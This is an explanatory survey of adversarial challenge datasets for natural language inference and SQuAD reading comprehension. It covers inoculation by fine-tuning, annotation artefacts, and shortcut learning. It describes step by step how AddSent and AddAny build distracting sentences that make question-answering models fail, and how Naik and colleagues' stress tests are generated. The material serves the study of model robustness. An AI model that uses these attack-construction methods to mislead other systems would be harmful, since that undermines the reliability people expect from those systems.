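# Inoculation by fine-tuning, and the shortcuts that models learn from adversarial test data

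## Challenge datasets, the two tasks, and what a shortcut is

A challenge dataset, often called an adversarial dataset, is a test set that researchers build to make language models fail even though they do well on an existing benchmark. The original dataset is the benchmark that supplied the model's first training and test data. The best-known early challenge datasets date from 2017 and 2018 and cover two tasks, natural language inference and reading comprehension. Models scored much lower on them, but a little further training on challenge examples often recovered much of the loss. In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (2019), Liu, Schwartz and Smith turned this into a diagnostic method. They fine-tuned a trained model on a few challenge examples, tested it again on both datasets, and inferred from the two scores what kind of weakness the challenge dataset had exposed. Whether that inference is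 correct depends on what the model learned from the extra training.

### Natural language inference and reading comprehension

In natural language inference (NLI), a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the pair as entailment if the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction if the two conflict, and neutral otherwise. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, gave their crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) the example premise "Two dogs are running through a field." The hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral, because the dogs may not be puppies and there may be no stick. "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction, because a dog cannot run and sit at once.

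About 2,500 workers wrote hypotheses of this kind for photo captions, one for each label. The resulting Stanford corpus, SNLI, has 570,152 pairs. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, repeated the procedure with premises from ten genres of American English, including fiction, travel guides and telephone calls. Their corpus, MultiNLI, has 433,000 pairs and is the original dataset for most of the NLI experiments discussed below. Its "matched" test set uses the five genres that appear in the training data, and its "mismatched" test set uses the other five.

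The reading comprehension task comes from the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (*SQuAD*; Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016). A model receives a Wikipedia paragraph and a question, and must pick out the span of text in the paragraph that answers the question. For example, the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity", taken from a paragraph in which precipitation "falls under gravity". Crowdworkers wrote up to five questions per paragraph and highlighted the answers, which gave 107,785 questions on 536 articles.

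The usual score for NLI is accuracy, the percentage of pairs that receive the right label. Since workers wrote one hypothesis per label, the labels are nearly balanced, and a program that always gives the most common one scores about 35%. SQuAD uses two scores, exact match and F1. Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to one of the human reference answers, while F1 gives partial credit for words shared with a reference answer. Both ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the".

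Take a pair of answers on which Rajpurkar and colleagues found people differing, "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough". Let the longer one be the reference and the shorter one the model's answer. Without the article the reference has four words and the answer two, and both of those occur in the reference. Precision, the share of the answer's words that are in the reference, is 2/2 = 1. Recall, the share of the reference's words that are in the answer, is 2/4 = 0.5. F1 is their harmonic mean:

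F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5 ≈ 0.67

The same answer scores zero on exact match. If a question has several reference answers, the highest F1 counts, and a dataset's score is the average over its questions. An answer that names the wrong person or place usually shares no words with the reference, so it scores zero on both measures.

### Training, fine-tuning and test sets from one source

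A neural network contains a large set of adjustable numbers. During training, a program runs labelled examples through the network and changes those numbers to reduce a loss, a measure of error. For NLI, the usual loss on one example is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. This loss depends only on p, not on how the model arrived at it. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) observes that if a crude rule gives the right label on most training examples, training does little to push the model to learn anything better.

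Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on new data. The word covers two steps in this literature. A developer may take a model trained on general text and fine-tune it on MultiNLI to make an NLI model. In inoculation, the researcher fine-tunes that NLI model again on a small number of challenge examples.

Five models recur in the experiments up to 2020:

- BiDAF, from Seo, Kembhavi and colleagues' *Bi-Directional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension* (2016), answers SQuAD questions by using attention, a way of weighting the words of one text by their relevance to another, between question and paragraph.
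- QANet, from Yu, Dohan and colleagues' *QANet* (2018), does the same task with convolution and attention, without the recurrent networks that read a text word by word.
- ESIM, from *Enhanced LSTM for Natural Language Inference* (2016), is an NLI model that reads both sentences in order with recurrent networks and then compares them.
- Decomposable attention, from *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference* (2016), matches words of the premise with words of the hypothesis and takes no account of word order.
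- BERT, from Devlin, Chang and colleagues' *BERT* (2018), first learns from unlabelled text and then needs only one added output layer and some fine-tuning to do either task.

All five are small beside the large language models of 2026, and the experimenters trained each for one task at a time.

To test a model, researchers normally set aside part of the data at random before training. The SQuAD team put 80% of its articles into a training set, 10% into a development set for tuning, and 10% into a test set. The test paragraphs are therefore new to the model, but the same pool of workers wrote the training and test questions under the same instructions.

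Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use a toy example to show what a test set from the same source as the training data can miss. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules sort these pictures correctly: by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three rules also work on a test set from the same source, because it has the same regularities. When the experimenters broke the link between position and label, the network's performance fell to random guessing, which showed that it had learned to use position.

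A rule like this one is a shortcut. It works on data from the same source as the training set but fails when the regularity it relies on is gone. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a classifier that detected pneumonia well in X-rays from several hospitals but poorly in X-rays from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease is more common at some hospitals than at others.

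### Artefacts in NLI data

An artefact is a surface pattern, introduced when a dataset is made, that predicts the right answer. NLI offers a simple way to look for one, because the hypothesis alone should not determine the label. Tsuchiya (2018), in *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data*, gives the example hypothesis "Two children are swimming in the pool". The label is entailment if the premise describes two boys swimming in the pool, neutral if it describes two girls playing basketball, and contradiction if it describes two women swimming in the pool. A classifier that sees only the hypothesis should therefore do no better than one that always picks the most common label.

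Three groups ran this test in 2018, with poor results for the SNLI and MultiNLI benchmarks. Tsuchiya used naive Bayes, a simple method that counts words. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, used fastText, an off-the-shelf text classifier that works from single words and word pairs. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a neural sentence encoder.

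| Accuracy (%) without the premise | SNLI | MultiNLI matched | MultiNLI mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common label | 34.3 | 35.4 | 35.2 |
| Naive Bayes (Tsuchiya) | 63.3 | – | – |
| fastText (Gururangan and colleagues) | 67.0 | 53.9 | 52.3 |
| Neural encoder (Poliak and colleagues, development set for MultiNLI) | 69.0 | 55.5 | 55.2 |

The premises in the mismatched column come from genres absent from the training data, yet the classifiers did almost as well there. New source texts did not remove the artefact, presumably because crowdworkers had still written the hypotheses, following much the same instructions.

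Gururangan and colleagues traced the regularities to the habits of workers who had to write three sentences quickly. Workers made the premise vaguer when they needed a sentence that was certainly true, replacing "dog" with "animal" or an exact number with "some" or "at least". They added a purpose, a cause or an adjective when the sentence had to be possibly true. They often used negation when it had to be false, so "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" are signs of contradiction. Length also helps predict the label in SNLI, where the median neutral hypothesis has nine words and 60% of entailments have seven or fewer. The instructions may have prompted some of these habits, since the example about the two dogs already contains "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose clause.

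Poliak and colleagues measured how far a single word gives the label away. For a word w and a label l they computed

p(l | w) = count(w, l) / count(w)

which is the share of hypotheses containing w that carry the label l. If "nobody" occurred in 100 hypotheses and 95 of them were contradictions, the value would be 0.95, and a classifier could usually stop at that word. Their survey took in ten NLI datasets, and the hypothesis-only model beat the most common label on six.

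Artefacts can come from automatic construction as well as from human writers. Tsuchiya found no such signal in SICK, whose sentences came from hand-written rules, and suggested that this might be why. But Poliak and colleagues scored 86.6% against a baseline of 65.4% on a dataset whose sentence pairs came from templates. This matters for challenge datasets because programs generate many of them.

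A regularity can also involve how the two sentences relate, which a hypothesis-only classifier would miss. McCoy and colleagues counted the MultiNLI training pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. The label was entailment in 2,158 of them and something else in 261. A model could do well on these pairs by treating full word overlap as entailment. It would correctly judge that "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", but would wrongly judge that "The actor was paid by the judge" entails it too.

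An artefact in the data does not prove that a model given both sentences relies on it. Gururangan and colleagues divided the test pairs into those their fastText classifier got right and those it got wrong. On matched MultiNLI, ESIM scored 86.2% on the first group and 59.3% on the second. This gap suggests that ESIM relies on the artefacts, though pairs without give-away words may simply be harder. Tsuchiya tested reliance more directly by taking two recurrent models trained on SNLI and replacing every word of every premise with a symbol for an unknown word. If the models had learned nothing from hypotheses alone, accuracy should have dropped to about a third. It fell from 76.8% to 54.1% in one model and from 81.4% to 48.6% in the other, so both had learned a good deal from hypotheses alone but also used the premise.

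Hypothesis-only classifiers are still used to check for artefacts and as part of methods to counter them. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) includes a hypothesis-only classifier built on ELECTRA, a pre-trained language model.

Deleting the easy examples can create new artefacts. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if a researcher removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word remains mainly in neutral and entailed pairs and becomes a sign that a pair is not a contradiction.

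### Two questions about a failed test

High benchmark scores had become hard to interpret just as they approached human level. In 2017 the best SQuAD system had an F1 of 84.7, against 91.2 for people, according to *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017). A year later BERT reached 93.2. Jia and Liang suspected that models were relying on patterns that happen to work on most test questions, and built Adversarial SQuAD by adding a distracting sentence to each paragraph. Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) suspected the same of NLI models in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*. They generated a set of "stress tests", several of them by adding an always-true phrase to MultiNLI sentences. Both groups designed their changes so that a careful reader would still give the original answer.

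Models did much worse on the altered text, but the drop alone does not show why. Liu and colleagues distinguish two possible causes. The original dataset may have lacked examples of the relevant kind, which the model could have learned to handle. Or the model may be of a type that cannot handle the phenomenon, whatever data it is trained on. The first problem calls for more varied training data and the second for a different model, though a single failure can have both causes. Inoculation was meant to separate them, on the reasoning that a few examples should be enough for a capable model with a gap in its training to recover, but not for an incapable one.

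That reasoning treats the recovered score as a sign that the gap has closed, but the score doesn't show what the model learned. Suppose a team adds the same irrelevant phrase to 10,000 NLI pairs, fine-tunes a model on 1,000 of them and tests it on the rest. The model may have become better at ignoring irrelevant text, or it may have learned only that this one phrase carries no information. Either would give the same score, because the fine-tuning and test examples come from the same construction procedure. The challenge set could expose a shortcut before fine-tuning because it differed systematically from anything the model had trained on. Once the model has trained on part of the set, the rest is an ordinary test set from the same source as the training data, with the same weakness as in the stars and moons example.

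McCoy and colleagues faced this difficulty with a challenge dataset they had built from sentence templates. Models trained on further examples from those templates did very well on it, but the researchers acknowledged that the models might have memorised the templates. To find out, they retrained the models without some kinds of example and then tested them on those kinds. Other researchers have used a variant construction, which targets the same weakness but changes surface details, such as the wording of a phrase or the position of the added sentence.

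## 2017–2018: Adversarial SQuAD and the cues its training examples taught

In the paper that introduced Adversarial SQuAD, Jia and Liang also retrained a model on adversarial examples and tested it on a variant of them. The model learned little that carried over to the variant. They reported this two years before the inoculation experiments on BiDAF and QANet.

Jia and Liang took the idea from image recognition, where researchers make a classifier mislabel a picture by adding noise too faint for people to see. The nearest equivalent for text would be a paraphrase, but a program that rewrites sentences often changes their meaning by accident. Jia and Liang changed the meaning on purpose. Suppose a question asks which city Tesla moved to in 1880. The sentence "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" shares many words with the question but doesn't answer it. A model that picks "Chicago"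 is treating two different statements as the same one. Jia and Liang call this weakness overstability, and it is the opposite of the image classifier's.

An example consists of a paragraph p, a question q and an answer a. The altered example is (p + s, q, a), where s is a distractor sentence added to the end of the paragraph. The right answer is still a, provided that s does not contradict it. Jia and Liang call the choice of the end "somewhat arbitrary", but they avoided the start because readers expect a topic sentence there, and the middle because an insertion could separate a pronoun from the name it refers to. The distractor's position turned out to matter a great deal when models were retrained on altered examples.

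### How AddSent builds a distractor

The main procedure, AddSent, has four steps. The paper's example is the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. A program changes the question so that the real answer no longer fits it. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, a database of word meanings. It replaces names and numbers with the nearest word in GloVe, a set of word vectors in which words from similar contexts lie close together. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign". If the program finds nothing to replace, it leaves the example as it was.
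2. The program picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one. The researchers defined 26 types and chose one fake answer for each. The real answer here is a proper noun that the software could not place in a narrower class, and the fake answer for that type is "Central Park".
3. About 50 hand-written grammar rules combine the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
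4. Five crowdworkers each correct the grammar of the statement, and three others throw out any version that is still ungrammatical or that contradicts the real answer.

AddSent then runs the model under test on each surviving version, up to five, and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. AddOneSent instead adds one surviving version at random, so it needs no access to the model and tests every model on the same sentence.

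AddAny doesn't require grammatical text. It starts with ten random common words and goes through them one position at a time. At each position, it tries 20 other common words and every word of the question, and keeps the word that most lowers the model's expected F1. Expected F1 is the average F1 of the possible answers, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. The result is gibberish full of words from the question. The search can take thousands of model queries for a single example.

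### What the distractors did to models and to people

Jia and Liang ran AddSent and AddOneSent on sixteen published models, using 1,000 random questions from the SQuAD development set. They had looked at only four of these models while designing the procedure. The AddOneSent average in the table below is calculated from the sixteen models' individual scores.

| F1 | Original | AddSent | AddOneSent |
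|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet ensemble (best on the original data) | 81.1 | 39.4 | 49.8 |
| Mnemonic Reader, single (best on AddSent) | 78.5 | 46.6 | 56.0 |
| BiDAF, single | 75.5 | 34.3 | 45.7 |
| Logistic regression | 50.4 | 23.2 | 30.4 |
| Average of sixteen models | 75.4 | 36.4 | 46.6 |
| People | 92.6 | 79.5 | 89.2 |

People also lost 13.1 points on AddSent, but mostly because of how it is scored, not because the distractors misled them. A group of three workers answered each version of a question, and AddSent counts the worst result among up to five versions. If each group had an independent 7% chance of error, at least one of five groups would err 30% of the time (1 − 0.93⁵ ≈ 0.30), whatever the added sentence was. Real errors cluster on the hard questions, so the true effect is smaller, but AddOneSent is clearly the fairer comparison. On AddOneSent, people lost 3.4 points and the models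 lost 29 on average.

When one of the four main models switched from a right answer to a wrong one, the new answer came from the distractor 96.6% of the time, compared with 27.3% for people. The researchers also read 100 failures of the BiDAF ensemble to see whether the distractors were fair. Seven distractors had small grammar errors, and only one distractor could pass for an answer to the question, because the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic".

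AddAny lowered scores even more, from an average of 75.7 to 6.7 on the four models tested. But its word strings were specific to the model under attack. Strings found against the single BiDAF model left Match-LSTM, another SQuAD model, at 58.4, while strings found against Match-LSTM itself lowered it to 7.6. AddSent found a weakness that the models shared, since its sentences carried over much better: those selected against BiDAF lowered Match-LSTM to 32.7, and those selected against Match-LSTM lowered it to 27.3.

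That weakness was a reliance on matching words. The BiDAF ensemble kept its correct answer more often when the question shared an exact phrase with the paragraph. A run of four words from the question appeared in the original paragraph in 41.5% of its successes and 21.0% of its failures. It also did better on short questions, since changing one word of a short question makes the distractor much less similar to it. In the same 100 failures, the distractor had a changed name in 75 cases, an antonym in 33 and a changed number or date in 17 (some had more than one change). To reject most of these distractors, a model would have had to recognize that the sentence was about a different person or thing than the question.

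### Retraining BiDAF

To find out whether a model could learn this, Jia and Liang needed a distractor for every training question. Crowdworkers were too expensive at that scale, so Jia and Liang ran only the first three steps and used the resulting sentences without correcting their mistakes. They trained one BiDAF model from scratch on the original data plus the altered copies, and a second on the original data alone.

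They tested both models on AddSent and on a variant, AddSentMod, which puts the distractor at the start of the paragraph and uses a different list of fake answers. The fake person, for example, is "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean".

| F1 of BiDAF | Trained on original data | Trained on original data and raw AddSent examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
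| AddSentMod | 34.3 | 39.2 |

The extra training reduced the performance gap on AddSent from 41.0 points to 4.7 and lowered the score on the original data by less than a point. On AddSentMod, the gap was still 35.9 points. AddSentMod is not inherently harder than AddSent, since the model without the extra training scored about the same on both. Jia and Liang concluded that the retrained model had probably learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject AddSent's usual fake answers.

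A simple example shows why ignoring the last sentence helps a model. It assumes that every paragraph has five sentences, that the answer is equally likely to be in each, and that only the sentence with the answer resembles the question. The last assumption is a simplification, but Wang and Bansal (2018) observe in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* that most SQuAD answers are in sentences built like the question. The example uses 60 such paragraphs and a copy of each with a distractor added. The table shows how many sentences resemble the question and how many of those contain the answer.

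| Sentences that resemble the question | In last place | In any other place |
|---|---|---|
| 60 original paragraphs | 12 of 12 hold the answer | 48 of 48 |
| 60 copies, distractor at the end | 0 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| 60 copies, distractor at a random place | 10 of 20 | 50 of 100 |

Before the augmentation, the sentence that resembles the question always holds the answer. In the first two rows together, which correspond to the training data for BiDAF, a question-like sentence in last place holds the answer only 12 times in 72, and one in any other place always does. A model that chooses by resemblance alone gets the 60 originals right but has two candidates in each copy. If it picks between them at random, it gets 90 of 120 right on average. If it instead ignores the last sentence whenever two resemble the question, it gets all 120 right without having to distinguish NBC from ABC. This rule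 doesn't change its answers on original paragraphs, because they have only one candidate.

Suppose the distractor moves to the start at test time. The real answer is now in sentences two to six, 12 times in each. In the 12 paragraphs where it comes last, the model follows the rule and rejects it. In the other 48, neither candidate comes last, so the model has to guess between them. It gets 24 of 60 right, fewer than the 30 it would have got without the rule. BiDAF did gain slightly on AddSentMod, so it must have learned a little besides this rule.

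The fake answers gave the model a second shortcut. SQuAD's training set has about 87,500 questions, and AddSent has one fake answer for each of 26 answer types. If every question received a distractor, each fake answer would appear in about 3,400 distractors on average and would almost never be the right answer. A model could therefore treat "Jeff Dean" as a sign of a wrong answer, much as it could treat "nobody" as a sign of a contradiction in MultiNLI.

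### Separating position from fake answers

AddSentMod changes both details at once, so its score doesn't separate the effects of the two shortcuts. Wang and Bansal added two more test sets. AddSentPrepend moves the distractor to the start of the paragraph and keeps the old fake answers, while AddSentRandom puts the distractor at a random place. Their model, BSAE, was a stronger successor to BiDAF. It added self-attention, which relates the words of the paragraph to one another, and ELMo, word vectors that a pre-trained language model computes for each context. In January 2018, BSAE was the third-best single model on the SQuAD leaderboard.

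They trained it on three datasets: the original data, the original data with AddSent examples, and the original data with examples from a new procedure, AddSentDiverse. Altered examples made up 20% of each of the last two datasets.

| F1 of BSAE, by training data | Original | AddSent | AddSentPrepend | AddSentRandom | AddSentMod |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 84.65 | 42.45 | 41.46 | 40.48 | 41.96 |
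| With AddSent | 83.76 | 79.55 | 51.96 | 59.03 | 46.85 |
| With AddSentDiverse | 83.49 | 76.95 | 77.45 | 76.02 | 77.06 |

Moving the distractor to the start lowered the score of the model trained with AddSent by 27.59 points, from 79.55 to 51.96. Using new fake answers as well lowered it by another 5.11, to 46.85. Position accounts for 84% of the total 32.70-point loss and fake answers for 16%. This split depends on the order of the two changes, and the reverse order can't be checked because no test set combined new fake answers with a distractor at the end. A model that already ignores the last sentence might lose nothing from a new name there, or the two cues might reinforce each other. Still, position was clearly the larger shortcut. The model trained on the original data scored within two points on all four altered test sets, so none was noticeably harder than the others.

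The AddSentRandom score fits this account. In a five-sentence paragraph, a random insertion lands at the end one time in six. A model that scored 79.55 in that case and 51.96 in the rest would average 56.6, not far from the measured 59.03. Of the model's wrong answers on AddSentRandom, 77.0% came from the distractor.

The result also agrees closely with the older one. AddSent training raised BiDAF's score by 35.6 points on AddSent and 4.9 on AddSentMod, and BSAE's by 37.1 and 4.9. In both cases only about 13% of the improvement carried over to AddSentMod, although BSAE was a much better model to begin with, and Wang and Bansal used a far smaller share of altered examples than in BiDAF's training, which included one altered copy per question.

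AddSentDiverse removes both cues. It inserts the distractor at a random place and draws the fake answer from the real answers to other SQuAD questions of the same type, so the same name is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The last row of the count above shows the effect of random placement. In the copies, a question-like sentence holds the answer half the time wherever it appears, so the model has to rely on some other difference.

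With this training, the scores on the four altered sets were all within a point and a half of each other. The model scored slightly lower on AddSent than the one trained with AddSent (76.95 against 79.55), most likely because it could no longer gain points by ignoring the last sentence.

Wang and Bansal then varied only the place of the distractor in the training examples, with four strategies.

| F1, by place of the distractor in training | AddSent (distractor last) | AddSentPrepend (distractor first) |
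|---|---|---|
| First | 60.22 | 79.81 |
| Last | 79.54 | 51.96 |
| Middle | 74.74 | 74.33 |
| Random | 76.33 | 77.38 |

Each model trained with distractors at a fixed end of the paragraph did best when the test distractors were at the same end, and scored 20 to 28 points lower when they were at the other end. The paper describes all four training sets as versions of AddSentDiverse, with varied fake answers, yet the scores in the "last" row are within 0.01 of the AddSent-trained model's. Varying the fake answers alone doesn't seem to protect a model when the distractor moves.

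The middle strategy did better than either end, but worse than random placement on both tests. The paper's appendix explains this by assuming that a model learns the distractor's position counted from the front and from the back, and adds the two. Distractors in the middle then teach the model to trust the first and last sentences too much. The authors tested this idea with two new training sets, which had the distractor as the third or the sixth sentence. Many SQuAD paragraphs are so short that a sixth sentence comes at the end, so they expected the model trained on the sixth place to handle distractors much better at the end than at the start. It scored 77.73 with distractors at the end and 64.42 with them at the start. For the third place they expected only a slight difference in the same direction, and the scores were 75.47 and 72.79. These successful predictions are better evidence for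 a position shortcut than the original drop, which could be explained afterwards in several ways.

A model trained with randomly placed distractors but AddSent's fixed list of names as fake answers scored 77.37 on AddSentPrepend and 73.65 on AddSentMod, which uses new names. When the training names also varied, the scores were 77.45 and 77.06. The name shortcut therefore accounted for a drop of about 4 points in the first model and about 5 in the model trained on AddSent.

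### What varied examples did not fix

Even after training with AddSentDiverse, BSAE scored 6.5 points lower on AddSent than on the original data. Wang and Bansal attributed part of this gap to antonyms. Word vectors come from the contexts in which words occur, and "domestic" and "foreign" occur in similar contexts, so a model that relies on these vectors has little information to distinguish them. They gave the model two extra yes-or-no inputs for each word, which indicate whether the other text (the question or the paragraph) contains a synonym of it and whether it contains an antonym.

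With AddSentDiverse training, these inputs raised the score on AddSent from 76.95 to 78.91 and brought the score on the original data back up from 83.49 to 84.49. The paper says that the inputs make the model more robust only in combination with adversarial training. Its figures for AddSent don't fully support this, since the inputs raised the score by about as much without adversarial training, from 42.45 to 44.60. On the original data, the inputs raised the score only when combined with adversarial training.

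The gain may reflect another regularity in how the adversarial examples were built. The synonyms and antonyms in the new input came from WordNet, as did the antonyms in step 1 of AddSent, so the input could flag the exact substitutions that the attack makes. A test with opposites that WordNet does not list would have settled whether the model had learned more than this regularity.

Names remained the bigger problem. Of the final model's errors on AddSent, 88 were on questions that it also got wrong without a distractor. Another 46, a third of the total, were answers taken from inside the distractor. These occurred mainly because AddSent had replaced a name, which neither the new inputs nor the varied examples addressed directly, or because the distractor was malformed and actually answered the question.

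In all of these test sets, the distractor is also a reworded copy of the question, and AddSentDiverse doesn't change that. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2020) tested other kinds of distractor in *A Robust Adversarial Training Approach to Machine Reading Comprehension*. They used AddSentDiverse to train QANet, two sizes of BERT, and ERNIE 2.0, a similar pre-trained model. Each gained between 24 and 31 points on AddSent. They then tested the models on three kinds of distractor that don't copy the question's form: the sentence containing the answer with the answer removed, a statement that something is not the case, and a version of AddAny with a larger vocabulary. The average gain on these was 1.7 points, and QANet got worse on all three.

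The comparison is a little unfair, because some of the new distractors had lowered scores only slightly, which left little to recover. But the larger BERT started from similar scores on AddSent (60.2) and the extended version of AddAny (64.1). Training with AddSentDiverse raised its AddSent score to 86.3 but its extended AddAny score to only 70.5.

Maharana and Bansal (2020), in *Adversarial Augmentation Policy Search for Domain and Cross-Lingual Generalization in Reading Comprehension*, found another limit. They used RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, and SQuAD 2.0, a later version of the dataset in which some questions have no answer and the model should say so. AddSentDiverse training carried over very well to paragraphs with two distractors, raising F1 from 45.31 to 76.52, but only slightly to paraphrased questions, where F1 rose from 43.67 to 45.23. When they inserted a distractor and also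 deleted the sentence containing the answer, so that the correct response was "no answer", the training lowered the score from 77.75 to 70.91. The model may have become better at choosing between two candidates without becoming better at judging whether a single candidate answers the question.

Some researchers still report only the recovered AddSent score. *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh, 2026), a student course project, trained ELECTRA on a mixture of SQuAD and AddSent examples and reported that this and a further training step closed 94.9% of the gap. It left tests on other adversarial datasets for future work. Like BiDAF's 70.4 before anyone moved the distractor, the 94.9% doesn't show whether the improvement would hold on adversarial examples built differently.

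### A rule that beats trained defences

A model can also improve on AddSent without training on any distractors. In *Model Agnostic Answer Reranking System for Adversarial Question Answering*, Majumder, Samant and Durrett (2021) left the question-answering model unchanged and reordered its answers using a simple rule about names.

The model first lists its ten most probable answers. Software that recognises names then marks the names in the question and in each sentence that contains one of those answers. Each sentence l gets a score, the number of words that occur in names both in the sentence and in the question q:

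score(l) = |names(l) ∩ names(q)|

The answer from the highest-scoring sentence wins, and where sentences tie, the model's own order decides.

In one of Jia and Liang's examples, the question is "What is the name of the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII?" The correct answer is John Elway, whose sentence in the paragraph mentions Super Bowl XXXIII. The distractor is "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." If the software marks both events as names, Elway's sentence scores 3 because it shares "Super", "Bowl" and "XXXIII" with the question, while Dean's scores 1 because it shares only "Bowl". The distractor had made the BiDAF ensemble switch its answer from Elway to Dean, and the rule would restore Elway as long as he was still among the ten candidates.

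Majumder and colleagues compared the rule with two more elaborate defences. QAInfoMax adds a term to the training loss that ties a model's internal representations of the paragraph, question and answer more closely together. The Syntactic Leveraging Network (SLN) encodes who does what to whom in the question and the paragraph. Both train on unaltered SQuAD. The AddSent scores below cover only the 787 questions that received a distractor, so they are lower than scores for the full set of 1,000.

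| F1 | Original | AddSent, altered questions only |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 89.4 | 40.9 |
| BERT with QAInfoMax | 87.7 | 41.8 |
| BERT with re-ranking | 80.2 | 61.2 |
| BiDAF | 72.4 | 21.4 |
| BiDAF with SLN | 72.3 | 22.8 |
| BiDAF with re-ranking | 72.3 | 45.4 |

The two trained defences added about one point each, and the rule added 20 to BERT and 24 to BiDAF. The paper does not compare the rule with training on AddSentDiverse, which helps far more than QAInfoMax or SLN. It also does not recommend the rule for building better systems. The rule lowered BERT's score on ordinary questions by 9 points, because the sentence with the most matching names is often not the one with the answer. Asked how long the fighting in the Seven Years' War lasted, the system chose a sentence that names the war over the one that gives the answer, six years. The system also ignores the type of question. Asked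 how an attempt to set up a Scottish Assembly went in 1979, it returned the name of the referendum instead of the answer, "failed".

The rule almost certainly works because of how AddSent makes its distractors. Step 1 replaces names, and 75 of the 100 failures that Jia and Liang examined had a changed name. A sentence about NBC does not match the name in a question about ABC, and the rule counts only matches of this kind. Majumder and colleagues did not break down their gains by type of change, so the link is an inference, but their second test supports it. In that test they appended short strings of gibberish, each with a fixed false answer such as "donald trump" or "new york". An earlier attack had found these strings by search, not by altering the question. Re-ranking changed BiDAF's score by between −0.3 and +5.3 points, depending on the type of question. However, the strings had also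 lowered BiDAF's score less, so re-ranking had less to recover.

If counting shared names gains 20 points on AddSent, a more complex trained defence with the same gain may have learned only to count shared names. Distractors that keep the question's names could test this. A distractor about ABC and foreign television distribution shares its only name with the question, as the true sentence does, so the rule could not separate them and would leave the choice to the model that chose the distractor in the first place.

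## 2018: The NLI stress tests and retraining on one added phrase

Jia and Liang's method does not transfer directly to NLI, because adding a claim to a hypothesis can change the label, whereas adding a sentence to a SQuAD paragraph leaves the answer unchanged. If "There are animals outdoors" becomes "There are animals outdoors and a child is watching them", the premise about two running dogs no longer entails it. Naik and colleagues therefore looked for changes with a predictable effect on the label. They also wanted a separate test for each weakness, so that a low score would indicate its cause. They took the name "stress test" from engineering, where it means running a system beyond its normal capacity to find its weak points.

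### From one model's errors to six tests

Naik and colleagues started from the errors of Nie and Bansal's stacked BiLSTM, which had the best result of any single model in a 2017 competition on MultiNLI. A BiLSTM is a recurrent network that reads a sentence in both directions. This model stacks several of them and turns each sentence in a pair into one vector before comparing the two.

The researchers sampled 100 of the model's errors on the matched development set and sorted them by likely cause. The most common was word overlap (29%), where the model tended to predict entailment when the sentences shared many words and neutral when they shared few. Negation was next (13%). For example, one premise says that enthusiasm for the Broadway *Lion King* is dwindling, and the hypothesis says that the show "is no longer enthusiastically attended". The model called this a contradiction, apparently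 because of "no". Antonyms accounted for 5%, numbers for 4%, long premises for 3%, and bad grammar or spelling for 3%. The researchers wrote tests for these six categories, which cover a little over half of the errors, but not for pairs that required world knowledge (12%), pairs that people also found unclear (6%), or errors with no visible cause (26%). A sample of errors on the mismatched set gave similar shares.

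The six tests fall into three classes. Competence tests require a skill, distraction tests add irrelevant text, and the noise test adds a typing error.

| Test | Class | What the program does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonymy | Competence | Replaces a word with its antonym | "…justified itself by failure" / "…justified itself by success" |
| Numerical reasoning | Competence | Changes or qualifies a number | "Tim has 350 pounds of cement…" / "Tim has less than 750 pounds of cement…" |
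| Word overlap | Distraction | Adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis | "The country's history has been turbulent and true is true" |
| Negation | Distraction | Adds "and false is not true" to the hypothesis | "The country's history has been turbulent and false is not true" |
| Length mismatch | Distraction | Adds "and true is true" to the premise five times | "…such a turbulent history and true is true and true is true…" |
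| Spelling error | Noise | Swaps two letters of one hypothesis word, or replaces one with its neighbour on the keyboard | "I saw Tipper with him at teh movie." |

For the antonymy test, a program takes a sentence from the MultiNLI development set, picks the likely sense of each noun and adjective, and replaces a word with an antonym from WordNet. The original sentence becomes the premise and the altered one the hypothesis. The program produced 1,561 pairs from the matched part of the set and 1,734 from the mismatched part, all labeled "contradiction". The label is sometimes wrong, because replacing a word with its antonym doesn't always produce a contradiction. Three annotators checked 100 pairs, and at least two agreed on contradiction for 86 of them.

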